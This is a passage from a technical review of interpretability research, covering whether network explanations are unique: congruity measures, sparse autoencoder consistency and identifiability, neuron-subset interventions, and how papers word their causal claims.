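Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. For each of two networks, they produce variants that should share its interpretation, for instance by altering parts that don't affect the network's behaviour. They then fit the best linear map from one variant's activations to another's, with a limit on how much the map can stretch, and use the remaining error as the distance between the two variants.

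Let p1 be the probability that a variant of network 1 is closer to another variant of network 1 than to a variant of network 2, and let p2 be the same probability with the networks reversed. Then

congruity = 1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|

If the two groups of variants are indistinguishable, both probabilities are 1/2 and the congruity is 1. If every variant is closer to its own group, both probabilities are 1 and the congruity is 0.

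The formula can also give a congruity of 1 for groups that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the variants of network 1 are almost identical, and each variant of network 2 lies at a distance of 1 from them, in a direction at right angles to the others. The variants of network 2 are then about 1.4 apart. Every variant of either network is closer to network 1's group than to network 2's, so p1 = 1 and p2 = 0. The congruity is 1 even though the groups do not overlap. Reporting p1 and p2 separately would make such cases visible.

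Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance between interpretations to the distance r between the two networks' activations. The upper bound includes the largest distance between implementations of each interpretation, so it is small only if all the implementations of each interpretation are alike. Even for an interpretation compared with itself, where the true distance is zero, the bound is at least twice this largest distance.

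The lower bound is

d(A1, A2) ≥ (r − δ1 − δ2 − Δ) / (L + 1)

where δ1 and δ2 measure how far each network's layers are from being linear functions of its output and the reverse, Δ limits the difference between the networks' outputs, and L limits how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the activations. But a lemma in the paper's appendix implies, under the same assumptions, that r is at most δ1 + δ2 + Δ. The right-hand side is then never positive, so this bound appears to rule out nothing. The support for congruity comes mainly from experiments.

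### Known programs and language models

The most direct test used networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for this task. Four sort the list and then check it, and two look for duplicates. One of those two replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. On three-number lists, for example, it turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, and 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1, which repeats 1.

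One experiment used Gupta and colleagues' strict training method to make 100 networks for each of six programs, with different sizes and weights. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs and 0.01 between networks with sorting programs and those with the other two. The networks give nearly the same answers, so the scores seem to reflect how they compute those answers. But the training constrained each network to follow its program, and ordinary training might not separate programs so clearly.

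Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could interpret Pythia-160M on this task and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B.

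The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than in the experiment with known programs. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design, which could lower the congruity between them even if they used the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva made the variants of each model by altering attention heads outside the known circuit in copies of it. The method therefore requires researchers to know which parts of a model are unimportant, although they don't need an interpretation of it. Their choice of alterations also determines the level of detail at which the method compares the models.

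Sun and Toneva used the same method to compare how GPT-2 predicts the next token in ordinary text with how it identifies a word's part of speech from a few examples. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was significantly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks, but not for articles or prepositions. They had expected this pattern because predicting the end of a sentence depends heavily on grammar. Neither task has a known program in GPT-2, so there is no independent way to check whether the higher scores reflect a shared algorithm.

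## Evidence from trained language models

Nobody knows the factors behind the text that a language model learned from, or the program that the model runs, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence instead of checking their findings against a known answer. Training the same kind of SAE twice shows whether the procedure gives a reproducible answer, although that answer may still describe neither the world nor the computation. Interventions on different groups of neurons are evidence about the computation, since two separate groups with the same effect can't both be the only cause of a behaviour. Neither kind of experiment measures the world latents, so claims about them depend on the assumptions of the recovery theorems or on labels that people supply.

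### Different seeds and different sizes

An SAE starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs with different seeds learned substantially different features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues reported overlap as low as 30% in some cases. The data may still determine a single best dictionary that training fails to find, as happened with three of the four kinds of SAE in the tests on artificial activations.

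Even if an SAE is perfectly reproducible, someone has to choose its dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A canonical set is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units don't divide into smaller ones. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 dictionary entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

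One test of completeness was to add entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new entry carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the contributions overlapped. Of the 1,536 entries in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

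Leask and colleagues tested whether entries are atomic by training a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, treating each of its 49,152 directions as a data point. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

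The parts are only approximate, because the meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the directions. "Einstein" could still be a single variable in the network's computation, since the decomposition uses only the geometry of the dictionary and not what later layers do with it. But the result is evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries get closer to indivisible units. As a dictionary grows, it adds information that smaller dictionaries miss, but it also merges simpler entries into more complex ones. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

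### How consistent training can become

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that SAEs can be much more consistent with suitable training. They compare two dictionaries by pairing each direction in one with a direction in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average similarity:

consistency = max (1/n) Σ |cos(di, d′j)|

The sum covers the n pairs. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same up to order, scale and sign.

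They trained several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 entries, on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The Top-K SAE, which allows only the k largest entries to be active, scored about 0.80. Random directions in the same space would score below 0.2. Paired entries with similar directions tended to have similar meanings. A language model gave their descriptions an average similarity rating of 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine similarity was above 0.58, and 1.7 when it was below about 0.11.

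A consistency of 0.80 does not contradict an overlap of 30%, because an overlap counts the features that have a counterpart, while consistency averages the similarity of all pairs. It is also a best case, since Song, Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings of each SAE to maximise this score. About one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58, which corresponds to an angle of more than 54 degrees. Rare entries were the least stable:

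| Activations per million tokens | Entries | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose the encoder E recovers every code with at most k active entries from its reconstruction, so that E(Dz) = z. If two such codes have the same reconstruction, then z = E(Dz) = E(Dz′) = z′, so they are the same code. This is the uniqueness that the spark condition guarantees. If reconstruction is also perfect, an existing theorem makes the dictionary unique up to order and scale, provided the data include a particular set of

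k × C(K, k)²

codes, where K is the number of entries and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them.

For 16 entries with three active, this set has 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. Song, Muhamed and colleagues ran a synthetic test of this size with only 50,000 samples, and the Top-K SAE scored 0.97 against the true dictionary. For 16,384 entries, even with only two active at a time, the set would be larger than any text dataset. Training can evidently succeed far outside the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not explain the consistency found in language models.

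Consistency between runs can also differ from recovery of the true dictionary. In another synthetic test, with 80 true directions and 160 dictionary entries, the score against the true dictionary was 0.95, but the score between runs was only 0.77. The comparison with the true dictionary matches only 80 of the entries, and the other 80 may vary from run to run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues describe consistency as a practical lower bound on recovery in their tests, but it is not a lower bound in general. An SAE whose dictionary was frozen at the same random directions in every run would score 1 between runs, yet its dictionary could have almost nothing in common with the true one.

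### Four conditions for an identifiable SAE

Two SAEs can agree on the dictionary and still disagree about which entries are active on a given text. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore require independent runs to agree on both the dictionary and the codes, up to order and sign. A small dictionary based on their proof shows the difference. It has four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If two entries can be active at once, the activation (1, 1) has at least two codes:

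(1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = ⅔(1, 0.5) + ⅔(0.5, 1)

Two SAEs with this dictionary could both reconstruct (1, 1) perfectly without sharing a single active entry.

Nelson and colleagues prove that the dictionary and codes are nearly identifiable under four conditions:

- The SAE reconstructs the activations accurately.
- The data cover the range of activations densely enough.
- Entries that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions.
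- Entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

They make the condition on directions precise by taking any two inputs and considering all codes z that use only the entries active on at least one of them. For some δ below 1, every such code must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The dictionary then roughly preserves lengths. Suppose two SAEs share a dictionary, and their codes z and z′ each reconstruct the same activation to within a distance e. The two reconstructions are at most 2e apart, so

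‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2e / √(1 − δ)

Accurate reconstruction therefore forces the codes to be close. The full theorem also covers dictionaries learned separately, which is why it needs varied data. The condition used here concerns only combinations of entries that occur, rather than every possible combination as in the classical version, so researchers can estimate it from a sample.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated its main arguments, with help from GPT-6 Astra, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They found that one of their assumptions about varied data was too weak. The corrected assumption requires that, whenever a particular set of entries is active, their values spread over a region with positive volume.

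In the paper's experiments, Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a Top-K SAE, one after another. They allowed negative entries, added a penalty for overlapping directions, and replaced the encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. On Pythia-160M the results were:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
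| With negative entries | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the new encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Each SAE had 40 active entries per input, so an overlap of 0.40 means about 23 of the 40 were also active in the other run. This SAE's dictionary similarity of 0.81 is close to the consistency Song, Muhamed and colleagues reported.

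Allowing negative entries raised the number to about 31. The penalty made the directions more distinct, which should help according to the theorem, but agreement between the codes fell. The new encoder gave the most accurate reconstruction and the lowest overlap. But on artificial data with randomly chosen directions, the version with all three changes reached an overlap of 0.997.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining gap comes from optimisation difficulties. The theorem's bound is also weak at these error levels. The activations have length 1, so an error of 0.148 corresponds to a distance of about 0.38, and the bound above is then at least 0.77. The codes have length roughly 1, so they could satisfy the bound and still be very different.

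### What a stable dictionary leaves open

If researchers overcame these difficulties and every run gave the same dictionary and codes, they would know that the fitting procedure has a stable optimum on these activations, but not which variables the network uses. This is because the procedure does not depend on anything after the layer it is applied to. For example, if someone kept the first eight layers of a model and replaced the rest with layers that use different directions, the activations at layer 8 and the dictionary fitted to them would stay the same, but the network would compute its output from different variables.

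An SAE dictionary also doesn't identify the world factors, because different sets of factors that generate the same texts lead to the same dictionary. Even SAEs fitted to untrained transformers can have entries that are easy to explain. To connect a dictionary with world factors, researchers have to assume that the activations are a sparse mixture of those factors.

Nelson and colleagues accept that stability doesn't show that a method has recovered a true process, but they call it a "bare minimum" for some applications. They write that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct". That claim is too strong because different descriptions can be compatible. The rotated layer had two exact descriptions, and a large dictionary may describe the same activations as a small one in more detail. Instability is a problem for the claim that a set of features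 is the only correct one, but not necessarily for the claim that it is useful.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Interventions test the network question more directly. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". With 18 random neurons removed from the same layers, the model still gave "Scar" a probability of 0.91. The group therefore affects the answer, but removing other neurons might produce the same change. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated this in smaller models by selecting groups of 12 neurons and testing all 4,096 subsets of each.

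The main experiment used two-step questions. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, for example, a model has to identify Simba and then name the killer, Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept the ones that each model could answer. For each of these, Yavuz chose 12 neurons by their measured and estimated effects and replaced their activations with their values on the simpler question of who the main character is. This interchange intervention was meant to carry over the intermediate answer, "Simba".

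Let m0 be the model's margin, the amount by which its score for the right answer exceeds its score for the intermediate one. A larger margin means more confidence. If an intervention on a subset S lowers the margin by Δ(S), the model switches its preference to the intermediate answer when

Δ(S) > m0

Replacing all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases, while random groups of 12 never did. The whole group was rarely necessary, as the smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer:

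| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by the full group | With separate subsets that each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The neurons outside these groups may contain more alternatives. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models.

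Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This result is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The cases on either side of the cut-off also differ in their models and questions.

Part of the relationship is arithmetic. If every neuron lowered the margin by a fixed amount and the effects added up, two non-overlapping subsets could each flip the answer only if the whole group's effect was more than twice the margin. That condition is easier to meet when the margin is small. The actual effects were close to additive, although larger subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their parts.

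The alternatives may therefore be compatible explanations. The 12 neurons may jointly hold one variable, the intermediate answer, with enough redundancy that changing only some of them is sufficient. These results are evidence against the claim that only one set of neurons can produce the change. They don't show that the model runs two different algorithms, whereas some pairs of explanations in the enumeration by Méloux and colleagues did describe different algorithms.

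### Neurons that matter without carrying the answer

In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the two answers by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up to almost exactly the group's effect, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. These results suggest that the neurons help the model find the right capital.

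Replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, however, had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Setting them to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, while resampling them from another question left that signal almost unchanged. The neurons therefore affect the answer, but the experiment provides no evidence that they carry information about which capital is right. Small networks with known programs showed a similar difference between setting activations to zero and replacing them with their average.

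The two interventions agreed more closely on the two-step questions. In Qwen3-1.7B, a group was selected by its response to zeroing. Setting this group to zero lowered the margin by 1.31 times the margin's original size, and resampling the group from another question lowered it by 1.37 times that size.

But these neurons did not carry only the intermediate answer either. When Yavuz took the groups selected for that answer and copied in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85–92%, roughly half the effect of copying from the matching simpler question. Part of the effect is therefore a general disruption of the right answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the groups represent only the intermediate one. Yavuz also tested only models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

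### How papers word their claims

A phrase such as "the circuit for this task" implies that the task has only one circuit. To measure how often papers use wording that is stronger than their evidence, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study in which they assigned each claim's method and wording to rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. A probe provides evidence on rung 1 (association), and activation patching provides evidence on rung 2 (intervention). "Correlates with" is on rung 1, "mediates" is on rung 2, and "encodes" and "the circuit" are on rung 3 (counterfactual). A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

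By this measure, 53.5% of claims had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one rung in 41.1% of claims and two rungs in 12.4%. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that came only from conventional phrasing, the share of claims with a gap fell to 47%.

Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications with some human oversight, and seven models then repeated the task. They agreed moderately on the size of the gaps, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Alpha was only 0.11 for confidence ratings. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% when given a fixed prompt.

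The paper is also inconsistent about the word "encodes". The annotators' instructions classify it as rung 3, but a checklist in the same appendix lists it as an example of association, which is rung 1. A claim that a layer "encodes" tense, if based on a probe, is therefore two rungs above its evidence under the instructions but on the same rung under the checklist.

The boundary between rungs 2 and 3 is also uncertain, because anyone can rerun a deterministic network with one activation changed. If we merged these rungs, only the 36 claims based on observation alone could have a gap, and the total would be between 12% and 20%. But we would miss the overstatement in "the circuit", which claims that the circuit is unique when the experiment found only one sufficient set of components. Joshi and colleagues write elsewhere that this overstatement is not a mismatch between rungs. The pilot study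 is therefore good evidence that strong wording is common, but it does not reliably measure how common. Joshi and colleagues also warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

As a remedy, they propose that researchers state the assumptions and limits behind each claim. Their checklist covers what quantity the researchers measured, what kind of evidence their method provides, and whether the claim needs a stronger kind. It also covers which alternatives they haven't ruled out, which conditions they varied, and where the result applies.

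For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, such a statement could be that replacing 12 neurons at the last token made the model prefer "Simba", that four of them were enough, and that nobody tested all the neurons outside the group. For experiments of this kind, Yavuz more specifically recommends running a control with activations from other inputs and reporting the sizes of the sufficient subsets and the original margin. For SAEs, Song, Muhamed and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, ideally broken down by how often features occur.

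### Explanations judged by their use

On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model, so it matters little if another explanation works equally well. In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that researchers choose practical tasks that stand in for a larger goal and judge methods by their success on those tasks. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than as a complete and universal set.

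There is some evidence that usefulness doesn't depend on uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that interpreted concepts have helped chess grandmasters improve and that steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, can make models refuse requests. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, the SAE with the most stable dictionary and codes did slightly worse than the other three on three of four practical measures. For example, its accuracy at detecting known concepts was 0.906, compared with 0.909 for the ordinary Top-K SAE. These differences are small, but they give no reason to think greater stability made the SAE more useful.

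Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes, including some built on SAEs, that fail on new kinds of data. Suppose the positive sentences in a test set are all about science and the negative ones are all about politics. A direction for topic would then predict sentiment perfectly, and the test could not distinguish it from a direction for sentiment. But the topic direction would misclassify a negative sentence about science. Success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if the task rules out explanations that would fail on other inputs.

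How much uniqueness researchers need depends on what they want to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowing the representation up to an invertible linear map and a shift is enough for yes-or-no classification. Steering may require only a concept's subspace, whereas editing a single fact requires the individual coordinates. This is close to the pragmatic view, since the purpose determines which differences between explanations matter.

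A pragmatist could also answer that identifiability has the same weakness. Nelson and colleagues prove their guarantee for the training distribution and don't claim that it extends to others. In both cases, researchers would have to test the explanation on the inputs they care about.

But testing on new inputs is not always enough. In the experiment with capital cities, the effect of setting the neurons to zero carried over to new questions, so it was a reliable way to make the model less confident. If the neurons held the answer, copying in their values from a question about another capital should have changed it, but this had almost no effect.
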